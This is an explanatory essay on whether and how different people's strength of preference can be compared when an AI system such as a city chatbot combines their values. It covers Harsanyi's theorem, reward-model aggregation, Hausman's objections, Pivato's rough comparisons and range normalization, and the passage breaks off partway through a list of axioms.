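# Comparing how strongly different people care when an AI system combines their values

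## Why strength of preference has no common unit

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's preference is stronger than another's, or that one person is better off than another. Economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether such claims mean anything. The argument now has practical importance for people who build AI systems, because a system that serves many people often has to follow a single policy, even when those people disagree about it and care to different degrees.

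Suppose a city offers a chatbot to all its residents and must decide whether it should write jokes about religion when a user asks for them. Of every 100 residents, 70 would mildly like it to and 30 strongly object. A majority vote would allow the jokes. A rule that weighs gains against losses would allow them only if each objector loses less than 2⅓ times (70 divided by 30) what each supporter gains. That ratio can't be worked out from a list of who prefers what, or even from a perfect record of how much each resident prefers one policy to another, as measured against that same resident's other preferences.

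### From a ranking to a utility function

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options they prefer. If only the order of the numbers matters, the function is ordinal, and the scores 3, 2, 1 carry the same information as 100, 2, 1. If the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, the function is cardinal. Representing strength of preference, or intensity, requires a cardinal function because the gaps show how much more a person prefers one option to another.

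The standard way to find the gaps goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and uses choices between lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana is scored 1 and the coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. They prefer the lottery when p is close to 1 and the strawberry when p is close to 0. At some probability in between, they don't mind which they get, and that probability is the utility of the strawberry. A utility of 0.5 means the strawberry is halfway between the other two, while 0.1 means it is hardly better than a coconut for this person.

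The method works for people whose choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory. They can compare any two lotteries and never rank them in a circle. Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries does not change which one they prefer, and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. For such a person, the utility of a lottery equals the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Their choices between lotteries therefore show which of two differences in utility is larger. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), an encyclopedia entry by the economist John Harsanyi, explains that the step from A to A′ is bigger for someone than the step from B to B′ exactly when they prefer a coin flip between A′ and B to a coin flip between B′ and A. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that numbers found this way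 only express a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed, but a problem remains even if he was right.

We chose bananas and coconuts as endpoints only for convenience. Suppose we instead put grapes, which this person likes even better than bananas, at 1, and lemons, which they like even less than coconuts, at 0, and the banana now scores 0.8 and the coconut 0.3. Every old score u becomes a·u + b, where a is the new distance between banana and coconut (0.5) and b is the coconut's new score (0.3). A strawberry that scored 0.5 now scores 0.55, still halfway between the banana and the coconut. The person would make the same choices on either scale, both among fruits and among lotteries over fruits. This holds for any positive a and any b, and the change from u to a·u + b is called a positive affine rescaling. It preserves the ratio of one gap to another within a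 single person's preferences but not the size of any one gap, so the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

### Adding two people's numbers

The arbitrary unit does no harm when only one person is involved, but it starts to matter when we add a second person's numbers to the same sum. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about two policies, X and Y.

| Scale | Ann: X, Y | Bob: X, Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Lowest score under X | Lowest score under Y |
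|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6, 2 | 5, 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Bob's numbers doubled | 6, 2 | 10, 16 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Ann's numbers raised by 10 | 16, 12 | 5, 8 | 21 | 20 | 5 | 8 |

With the original numbers, X has the higher total. If Bob's numbers are doubled, Y does, although Bob would still make exactly the same choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) conclude in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's gap between coffee and tea is twice Bob's gap between beer and vodka.

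Temperature scales also have arbitrary units, but we can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same ice water and then in the same boiling water. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we do not seem to have any such "outside thing" for utility. Starting from that remark, Caradonna and Raines work out in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) what an outside thing would have to be. In their simplest case, it is a good such that t more units of it raise each person's utility by t, wherever they start from. A utility gap of t can then be interpreted the same way for each person, as the worth of t units of the good. Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner is justified in treating these numbers as sharing a scale, and do not claim that the numbers measure what people feel. Money is the obvious candidate for the good, but it fails this simple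 test if an extra hundred dollars matters more to a person when they are poor than when they are rich. It is hard to name a better candidate for a dispute about religious jokes.

The last row of the table shifts Ann's zero point by adding 10 to each of her scores, but keeps her unit the same. Both totals rise by 10, so X still wins. Rules that add utilities therefore need comparable units but not comparable zero points. A rule that puts the worst-off person first needs comparable levels, which means it must be possible to say whether Ann under one policy is better off than Bob under another. The best-known such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst-off person does best. On the original numbers it picks X, where the lowest score is 5, over Y, where it is 2. Once Ann's scores rise by 10, it picks Y, because the lowest score there is now 8 and the lowest under X is still 5.

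The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the distinction formally, following the economist Amartya Sen. Units are comparable when only rescalings of the form a·u + b leave the information unchanged, with the same a for everyone but a b that may differ from person to person. Levels are comparable when any stretching of the numbers must be the same for everyone. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. Suppose that utilities are cardinal and that Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Bob in another, and the same holds for a second, better pair of situations. Then Ann's gain from the first to the second equals Bob's, which ties their units together.

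In daily life people mostly compare differences. Harsanyi's example is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People have long disputed whether that question can have a true answer, but it is a question about units, as is the one about the chatbot.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its free weights

One might hope that a good argument for adding utilities would also tell us what units to add them in. The most famous such argument is the theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved. It has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. So do the preferences of a moral observer, who ranks the options from an impartial standpoint. And the observer respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries,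 the observer is too. (Later versions add that if a lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody, the observer prefers it, which makes all the weights below positive.) In the notation of d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the observer's utility function W must then have the form

W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + βₙUₙ + γ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individual utility functions, the βs are fixed weights and γ is a constant. Alignment researchers who cite the theorem put an AI system in the observer's place, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, and conclude that a rational system which respects unanimity has to maximize a weighted sum of human utilities.

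Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's fruit example shows where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. The observer's scale runs from 0 (coconuts for both) to 1 (bananas for both). How good is it, on the observer's scale, to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

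In one coin flip, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each faces the same odds in both flips, so each is indifferent between them, and by unanimity so is the observer. The value of the joint gift must therefore equal the value of the apple for Ann alone plus the value of the strawberry for Bob alone. Ann finds an apple as good as a 60 percent chance of a banana, and Bob is unaffected, so the apple for Ann alone is worth 0.6·w, where w is the observer's value for "Ann gets a banana, Bob a coconut". By the same reasoning, the strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.8·v, where v is the observer's value for "Ann gets a coconut, Bob a banana". The joint gift is therefore worth 0.6·w + 0.8·v.

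That is the weighted sum, and w and v are the weights. Since bananas for both score 1, w and v add up to 1. The premises require both weights to be positive but don't otherwise determine their values. With w and v both at 0.5, a strawberry for Bob alone scores higher than an apple for Ann alone, 0.4 to 0.3. With w at 0.7 and v at 0.3, Ann's apple scores higher, 0.42 to 0.24. Whoever chooses w has to judge whether moving Ann from her worst fruit to her best matters as much as doing the same for Bob, which is the same problem as finding a common unit.

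Sen pressed this point against reading the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. As d'Aspremont and Mongin report the objection, nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. If we double Bob's numbers, we have to halve his weight to keep the observer's ranking the same. D'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by adding conditions. They let the utility numbers vary while the preferences behind them stay fixed, require the observer to rank options by the numbers alone, and assume anonymity, meaning that swapping the numbers among people makes no difference. These conditions appeal only to someone who already thinks a 5 for Ann means the same as a 5 for Bob. In d'Aspremont and Mongin's framework, one of the observer's rationality axioms is equivalent to assuming that units are comparable.

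Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the basis that someone with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone would count everyone equally. But that person has to rank being Ann with an apple against being Bob with a strawberry, which already requires comparing the strength of their preferences. Philosophers disagree about how Harsanyi's original theorem relates to such comparisons. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes them, Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it, and Jacob Nebel held that it neither presupposes nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel because they take the quantities in the sum to be the observer's own values, tied to each person's scale by a weight. Their reading fits the derivation above, where w and v are moral judgments that aren't derived from facts about Ann or Bob.

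The choice of common unit matters a good deal. Three well-known rules are Harsanyi's sum of lottery utilities, relative utilitarianism (which first gives everyone's scale the same length) and Nash welfare (which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them). Caradonna and Raines prove that all three amount to adding comparable utilities and differ only in the common unit.

### Where the scale enters in an AI system

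In a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat alignment from human feedback as a pipeline that leads from people's judgments to a learned objective and from there to a system's behaviour. A version that takes strength of preference seriously has five steps. For the city chatbot, the developers would

1. collect judgments, for instance by showing residents pairs of replies and asking which is better;
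2. estimate each resident's utility function over the possible policies;
3. put all those functions on one scale;
4. combine them, for instance by adding;
5. adopt the policy with the best result.

Developers choose the scale at the third step. The first two steps treat each resident separately and, even when carried out perfectly, produce functions with arbitrary units. The fourth step is arithmetic that depends on the third. Developers can also impose a scale at the first step without noticing, for example by using a survey that asks for ratings from 1 to 10.

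The most widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has no visible third step. Developers pool comparisons from many annotators and use them to train a single reward model, which scores the AI system's outputs and serves as the target for further training. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a person picks one over the other. The method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really do disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences and fixes the trade-offs between people without showing how.

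Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work through an example with the same proportions as the chatbot case. A new option has utility 1 for 70 percent of users and a large negative utility for the other 30 percent, while a default option has utility 0 for everyone. If the minority's utility is −10, the average utility of the new option is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, far below the default. Standard reward learning still scores the new option higher, no matter how large the minority's loss is.

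Given these numbers, this is plainly an error, but the numbers are already in a common unit. Aouad and colleagues aim to maximize average utility, citing Harsanyi, and their model makes the average meaningful by assuming that random noise of the same size affects everyone's choices. Someone who thought the minority had only answered more carefully than the majority could write −2 instead of −10. The average would then be 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and standard reward learning would have picked the better option.

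### The same gap between moral theories

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they asked how to act under moral uncertainty, when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option's choice-worthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The most widely discussed proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is calculated by multiplying the option's choice-worthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the products. Here theories take the place of people and choice-worthiness replaces utility.

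Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice that would halve average well-being and quadruple the population. The choice is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being. It is required under total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum, because four times as many people at half the well-being doubles the total. Weighing the two theories requires comparing how wrong it is to make the choice on the first with how wrong it is to refuse it on the second. Suppose a billion people live at well-being 10. The choice lowers the average by 5 points and raises the total by 10 billion. Adding those raw figures would decide nearly every such case in favor of total utilitarianism, merely because its figures are in the billions. With a credence of 0.7 in the average view and 0.3 in the total view, the right answer depends on whether the stakes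 on the total view are more than 2⅓ times those on the average view, and neither theory specifies that ratio.

Several philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never or almost never possible, and some reject the rule for that reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the problem "formally analogous" to the problem of comparing preferences between people. They propose to treat both by normalization, which means rescaling each function by a fixed method so that the numbers can be added. The methods they study make a statistical property, such as range or variance, equal across all functions.

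### Irrelevant alternatives

Such a rule has to derive Ann's unit from her own utilities. Her scores for X and Y alone are not enough, because rescaling can make the gap between them any size. The rule has to compare that gap with other gaps in a longer list of options, the option set. This conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the choice between two options should not depend on what other options are listed. The formal versions of this requirement compare two situations. In the version for rankings, if everyone ranks x against y the same way in both situations, then the collective ranking of x and y should be the same in both, whatever people think of the remaining options. The version for utilities replaces "ranks x against y the same way" with "gives x and y the same numbers".

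A voting example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a violation. Fifteen people rank four options, and each option earns 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. Then one person, who already preferred x to z, moves x from second place to first and z from third to last. Now x beats z by 52 to 51, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

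Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet this requirement along with a few mild ones. The rule must also produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, follow unanimous preferences, and not let one person dictate. Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not help so long as units remain incomparable. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain why in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Independence means that the rule can use only two numbers per person to rank x against y, one for each option. Any change to two numbers that keeps their order is also a positive affine rescaling. For example, dividing by 4 and adding 9.5 turns 2 and 6 into 10 and 11. Because units are incomparable, the rule must ignore such rescalings, so it treats a slight preference for x over y the same as an overwhelming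 one. It therefore cannot use anything the lotteries revealed about strength of preference, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

If people's utilities can be measured in comparable units, Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies, and the plain sum of utilities meets all of his conditions. Without such units, designers who want to keep all of the milder conditions can only make strength of preference count by measuring each person's preferences against a set of options. Including a policy that nobody will adopt in that set can then change which of two others ranks higher.

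## Whether it can be a fact that one person cares more than another

Suppose each resident who objects to the city chatbot's religious jokes loses five times what each supporter gains. If that is a fact, the developers can try to find it out, and a scaling rule that counts the loss and the gain as equal is mistaken. If there is no such fact, more data won't help, and anyone who proposes a scaling rule has to defend it on other grounds. "Caring more" can also mean either feeling something more intensely or something about preferences alone, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for the other.

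### Robbins and the assumption of equal capacity

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that the British economist Lionel Robbins had persuaded his whole profession that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless. In a 1932 essay, Robbins attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total welfare because an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have. He objected that this argument compares the satisfactions of different people, and that a rich person might get more out of money than a poor one. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, explains that Robbins accepted only two kinds of scientific test, introspection and observation. Ann can compare two of her own satisfactions by introspection, but nobody can look into both her mind and Bob's. People make such comparisons every day, but they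 have based them on very different assumptions at different times and places, and Robbins took this as evidence that the assumptions are conventions.

Robbins did not conclude that we should stop comparing people's utilities. In a 1938 comment, quoted at length in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism". He thought that political calculations which fail to treat people as equal are, in most cases, morally revolting. He only wanted economists to say that a tax raises social welfare *if* people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and to admit that the justification for that assumption is "more ethical than scientific". He opened the comment, republished as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by calling the practical implications of the dispute very slender. Kenneth Arrow, not Robbins,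 wrote in 1951 that comparing utilities between people has no meaning.

A developer who followed Robbins would say that if an objector's strong concern counts more than 2⅓ times as much as a supporter's mild one, then banning religious jokes raises total satisfaction. The developer would also say who decided that it counts that much.

The lack of a test does not by itself show that there is no fact. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. A claim is underdetermined when the evidence is consistent with both it and some incompatible rival. It is indeterminate when, in addition, no independent fact makes one of the two correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that physical theory is underdetermined by all possible observations, but he did not think it was indeterminate. Our inability to look into two minds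 at once shows only that comparisons are underdetermined. Concluding that there is no fact requires a further premise, such as that a claim no possible test could settle can't be true or false.

List also argues that even indeterminacy would not make comparisons impossible. Quine thought translation was indeterminate because different schemes for assigning meanings fit everything speakers do, but translators manage by following long-standing conventions. People can settle comparisons of utility in a similar way, either by giving certain states of affairs the same moral significance for everyone or by positing a fixed link between utility and something observable. Either step gives a definite answer that isn't arbitrary, but the answer still depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the evidence. Robbins said something close to this in 1938.

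### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi agreed that nobody can observe another person's feelings, but he regarded comparisons as ordinary judgments that people make well or badly. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, someone has to decide who needs it most, and philosophical doubts don't justify letting everyone go hungry. His method was to imagine being in the other person's position, with their tastes, education, social background and values, and to ask how much satisfaction one would then get. Someone who hates seafood applies the method wrongly if they judge a fish lover's dinner by their own tastes.

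The method depends on what Harsanyi called the similarity postulate, the assumption that two people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for the known differences between them. He conceded that no observation could test this, but replied that scientists also rely on principles they can't test, such as preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the same data.

Harsanyi is therefore much closer to Robbins than their reputations suggest. Both thought that comparisons require a presumption that people are alike, but Robbins considered it an ethical assumption, while Harsanyi considered it a principle of inference. Harsanyi's view looks stronger where people are plainly similar, as with hunger, because it would be odd to suppose a large hidden difference without any sign of one. It looks weaker for the chatbot, because a developer who has never been religious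 has to imagine a lifetime of faith and may have little idea how much to adjust for that difference.

Imagining being someone else may also fail to show how strongly that person cares. Suppose Ann imagines being Bob so completely that she takes on all his preferences. She then knows how he ranks every option and every lottery, but this only gives her Bob's utility function, whose unit is still arbitrary. She may learn something further from how the imagined reactions feel if "caring more" is about feeling, but there is nothing further to learn if it is only about preference. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, made this objection in 1995. And if Ann would rather be Bob in his situation than Carol in hers because she believes Bob is better off, her preference can't be the evidence for that belief.

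### If utility only represents preference

Hausman took literally the textbook statement that utility does nothing but represent preferences. On this view a person's preference is satisfied when the world is as they want it, whether or not they feel any satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out his argument in three premises:

1. The only way to compare preferences is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1.
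2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons between people is untenable.

Hausman concluded that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences.

He argued mostly for the first premise. If only the order of Ann's preferences means anything, we can say only that she is at the top of her ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below her won't place her more exactly, because we can always split one option into several, and once the options include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides. If the gaps between options also have sizes but the scale is unbounded, every position on it is infinitely far from the top and from the bottom. Only a scale with a top and a bottom allows a comparison. If Ann is 0.8 of the way up hers and Bob is 0.5 of the way up his, her preferences are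 better satisfied than his.

Hausman argued that it makes sense to call Bob's worst outcome worse than Ann's only if we have slipped in some other notion of utility, such as suffering. In their worst outcomes, neither of them has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. This argument doesn't involve fairness, which defenders of the zero-one rule usually appeal to.

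The second premise is easier to accept once one sees that Hausman's scale covers everything the person has ever conceived of, not just the options in the decision at hand. Suppose Ann is at 0.8 on this scale and then conceives of a life twice as far from her worst as her previous best was. She drops to 0.4, although nothing about her life has changed. People who are good at imagining bliss count as badly off, and people can apparently improve their position by cultivating modest wants. Hausman thought these results followed from identifying well-being with satisfied preferences, so he blamed that theory rather than the rule.

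In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the first premise because other rules exist, such as equalizing the variance of people's scores or their average distance from the median. This refutes the claim that only the zero-one rule can put preferences on a common scale, but it doesn't fully answer Hausman. When Ann's and Bob's scores have the same variance, the move from worst to best may still count for more for Ann than for Bob. If both go from having nothing they want to having everything they want, Hausman can ask what the extra amount consists of. To answer him, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would need either a different idea of what a comparison measures or a defence of their rule on grounds other than truth.

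Weintraub also holds that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of the good. Developers can avoid the third premise by combining preferences because they think people are entitled to a say, without claiming that satisfied preferences are what makes a life go well. But if they rely on Hausman's first premise to justify the zero-one rule, they need each resident's full scale, from the worst thing that resident can conceive of to the best. His argument doesn't support setting 0 and 1 at the worst and best of three chatbot policies, and he said explicitly that this was a different rule.

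### Rough comparisons

Some comparisons seem obvious despite these doubts. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe along with everyone she loves, and Juan, who is dying of hemorrhagic fever along with his family. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. One can answer without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's well-being against another Roman's. Pivato proposes accepting such comparisons and leaving close cases open.

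His other argument starts from comparisons that people make within their own lives. Therapy, education and age change what a person wants and enjoys, yet someone who saves for retirement judges that their older self, who may have quite different tastes, will get more from the money. Pivato reasons that if people can compare minds across changes like these, they can plausibly compare at least some minds that belong to different people. The argument is better support for the claim that such comparisons are possible than for the claim that they are very accurate, because a retired person remembers being young, while Ann has no memories of being Bob.

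Rough comparisons can sometimes decide a question without any numbers. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) adapts Harsanyi's story of the spare concert ticket. Isolde is a pianist who adores Chopin and has complained for months that the concert is sold out. Jack only wants to avoid a dull evening at home. From worst to best, the possible positions are Isolde without the ticket, Jack without it, Jack with it and Isolde with it. Giving Isolde the ticket is therefore better for both the worse-off and the better-off person, since Jack without it is better off than Isolde without it, and Isolde with it is better off than Jack with it.

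This method can't settle the chatbot case because it requires pairing each loser with a different winner whose gain clearly outweighs the loss. A ban has 30 winners, too few to pair with its 70 losers. Allowing the jokes has enough winners, but each gains too little.

A range of possible exchange rates can settle more cases. Pivato imagines a "hedometer", an instrument that would measure anyone's well-being in standard units. None exists, but we might have a set of candidates that includes the correct one, and prefer a policy when it comes out ahead on all of them. Suppose the candidates put an objector's loss at anywhere from 3 to 10 times a supporter's gain. If each supporter gains 1 unit, the 30 objectors lose at least 90 in total and the 70 supporters gain 70, so the ban comes out ahead on every candidate. With a range from 1 to 4, the objectors' total loss lies between 30 and 120, so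 the candidates disagree about the ban. The candidates could come from a jury whose members each make their own comparisons. Pivato counts only the comparisons on which the whole jury agrees, because majority votes could produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

For close comparisons between people that remain open, Pivato offers two readings, each with an analogy from physics. There may be a fact about who cares more that we can't detect, just as in classical physics one of two distant events may have happened first even if our clocks are too crude to show which. Or there may be no such fact, just as in special relativity "first" has no meaning for some pairs of events.

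On the first reading, developers can put probabilities on the candidates, but the result can depend on whose gain or loss they use as the unit. Suppose an objector's loss is equally likely to be 1 or 4 times a supporter's gain. The average is 2.5, so the 30 objectors lose 75, more than the 70 that the supporters gain, and a ban wins. If the objector's loss is the unit, a supporter's gain is equally likely to be 1 or ¼, which averages 0.625. The 70 supporters then gain 43.75 and the objectors lose 30, so the jokes stay. Averaging works only if the candidates already share a unit that belongs to neither group. A true hedometer would supply one, but uncertainty about the ratio does not. On the second reading, there is no true ratio to be uncertain about, and the two policies remain unranked.

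### What a common unit can establish

Caradonna and Raines ask when people's utility functions have a common unit, such that adding t of it raises everyone's utility by t. The unit can be any systematic way of changing a situation by an amount t, not just a physical good, provided that a change of zero leaves everything as it was and that a change of t followed by a change of s has the same effect as a change of t + s.

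Suppose a town has two public goods, parks and libraries. Each resident's utility is a weighted average of the logarithms of the two amounts, and the weights differ between residents. Doubling both goods raises everyone's utility by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, regardless of their weights or the starting amounts. Proportional growth in both goods is therefore a common unit for this town, but an extra acre of park is not.

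Caradonna and Raines prove a test for whether a common unit exists. It applies to smooth utility functions over situations that vary continuously, under a mild regularity condition. A common unit exists exactly when, in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. The condition can also be stated using each person's gradient, which lists how fast their utility rises as each feature of the situation increases. In every situation, no weighted sum of the gradients may equal zero when the weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative.

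We can apply the test to a simplified chatbot. The city can vary how freely the chatbot jokes about religion, r, and how fast it answers, s. Ann's utility is r + s and Bob's is −r + s.

| Utility functions | A common unit | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann r + s, Bob −r + s | one more unit of speed | 2s |
| Ann r + s, Bob −2r + 2s | ¼ unit more joking with ¾ unit more speed | −r + 3s |

In the first row, an extra unit of speed raises both utilities by 1. The effects of the jokes cancel in the total, so the planner is indifferent to them. The second row doubles Bob's numbers without changing his preferences. Speed alone is no longer a common unit, but the package in the table raises both utilities by 1, and the planner now prefers fewer jokes. Both rows pass the test. If the city could vary only the jokes, no change would please both Ann and Bob, so there would be no common unit.

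So a planner who has found one common unit may have missed others that lead to different policies, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among them takes further economic or moral considerations. We also learn little about feelings from their result. By another of their theorems, two people with identical preferences share a unit only if their utility functions differ by a constant. If Ann had a double who ranked everything as she does but felt every joy and disappointment twice as strongly, the two would have exactly the same utility gaps in any common unit. Someone who thinks strength of preference is a matter of feeling will object that this leaves out the difference in question, though Hausman could reply that preferences never included that difference.

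### Three ways to defend a scaling rule

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve. Someone who puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 might be claiming that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. They might instead think that the distances differ but that it is fair to ignore this, perhaps because a person with extremely strong preferences (a "utility monster") would otherwise decide everything. Or they might think there is no fact about the distances and use the rule as a convention that lets people reach an equitable agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose among the three. They disagree with each other about whether their own criterion, equal say, has any bearing on the true comparison, though they think it clearly bears on the other two aims.

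The most obvious objection, that some people just do care more, can defeat one of these defences without affecting another. Suppose again that objectors lose five times what supporters gain. With only two policies listed, the zero-one rule counts every resident equally and allows the jokes by 70 to 30. If the rule is meant to report the true comparison, it is wrong by a factor of five. It may still be defensible as a fair procedure, since it ignores the difference on purpose. But its defender then has to explain why the developers should measure strength within each person's preferences and disregard it between people. The defender also can't tell the city that the winning policy does the most good overall, because that claim depends on the comparison they have given up. If there are no true comparisons, the objection fails, because it can't be true that objectors lose five times what supporters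 gain.

Sen objected that the zero-one rule is arbitrary, because other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One of them gives each person's worst option 0 and makes their scores add up to 1. Suppose the zero-one rule gives Ann scores of 0, ½ and 1 for three policies, and Bob 0, 0 and 1. Under Sen's alternative, Ann's scores become 0, ⅓ and ⅔ while Bob's stay the same, so his move from worst to best now counts 1.5 times as much as hers. If the rules are meant to report facts, at most one can be right about Ann and Bob, and symmetry is no evidence for either. If they are meant to be fair, symmetry matters, but both rules have it, so we still need to explain what people should have equal amounts of. A convention can be somewhat arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on, but the choice between these rules favors Ann or Bob, and Ann can reasonably ask why she should accept it.

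The strongest objection to the first defence is that the comparison depends on the option set. How much Ann cares about religious jokes compared with Bob can't change because the city lists another policy that nobody will adopt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept the parallel point for moral theories: if a normalization describes how theories really compare, it should stay the same from one decision to the next. Someone who defends a rule as fair can answer that people influence particular decisions, so it makes sense to equalize their influence over the options being considered. Doing so gives some power to whoever writes the list of options. If the rule is a convention, this problem is mostly practical, and the city can reduce it by fixing the list before anyone knows which policy a longer or shorter one would help.

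## Range normalization, which gives everyone the same distance from worst to best

Range normalization, or the zero-one rule, scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Kenneth Arrow discussed it in 1951 and credited it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. Economists and philosophers have proposed it many times since and criticized it almost as often, according to Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*. For a person with utility function u, the new score of an option x is

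(u(x) − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that person's lowest and highest utilities in the option set. Replacing u with a·u + b makes no difference, because b drops out of both subtractions and a drops out of the division. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no range to divide by, so they simply score 0 everywhere, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the city considers a third policy for its chatbot, which allows only gentle jokes about religion.

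| | Any jokes | Gentle jokes | No jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 70 supporters, original utility | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Each of 30 objectors, original utility | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Each supporter, rescaled | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each objector, rescaled | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Total of rescaled scores | 70 | 77.5 | 30 |

If the list had only the first and last policies, the rule would amount to a majority vote. Including the middle policy lets strength of preference count. Moving from any jokes to gentle jokes, supporters lose a quarter of their range while objectors gain five-sixths of theirs, so gentle jokes win even though 70 residents prefer any jokes. The objectors' larger original numbers don't affect the result.

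### Why some axioms leave only the zero-one sum

Economists call the rule that adds up these scores relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that only this rule satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weakened independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the part that prevents a rule from responding to strength of preference.

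The weakened requirement applies only to redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everyone. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) states a version in which changes in people's views of redundant options can't affect the ranking of the others. Suppose every resident thinks gentle jokes are exactly as good as a coin flip between any jokes and no jokes. If they all came to think gentle jokes were as good as a 90 percent chance of any jokes and a 10 percent chance of no jokes, the ranking of the other two policies should stay the same.

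*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives the rule more simply from closely related axioms. It starts from Harsanyi's result that a rational planner who respects unanimity maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's utilities can be put on a zero-to-one scale without loss of generality, because the weights can still take any value and can even depend on people's preferences. A planner could give extra weight to residents with unusual preferences to protect minorities, or very little weight to residents with bad taste. The paper then uses three axioms to remove this freedom in choosing the weights.

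1. *Separability.* The rate at which the planner trades Ann's interests against Bob's depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. With at least three people, it follows that Ann's weight can depend only on her own preferences, so there can't be a bonus for being unusual.
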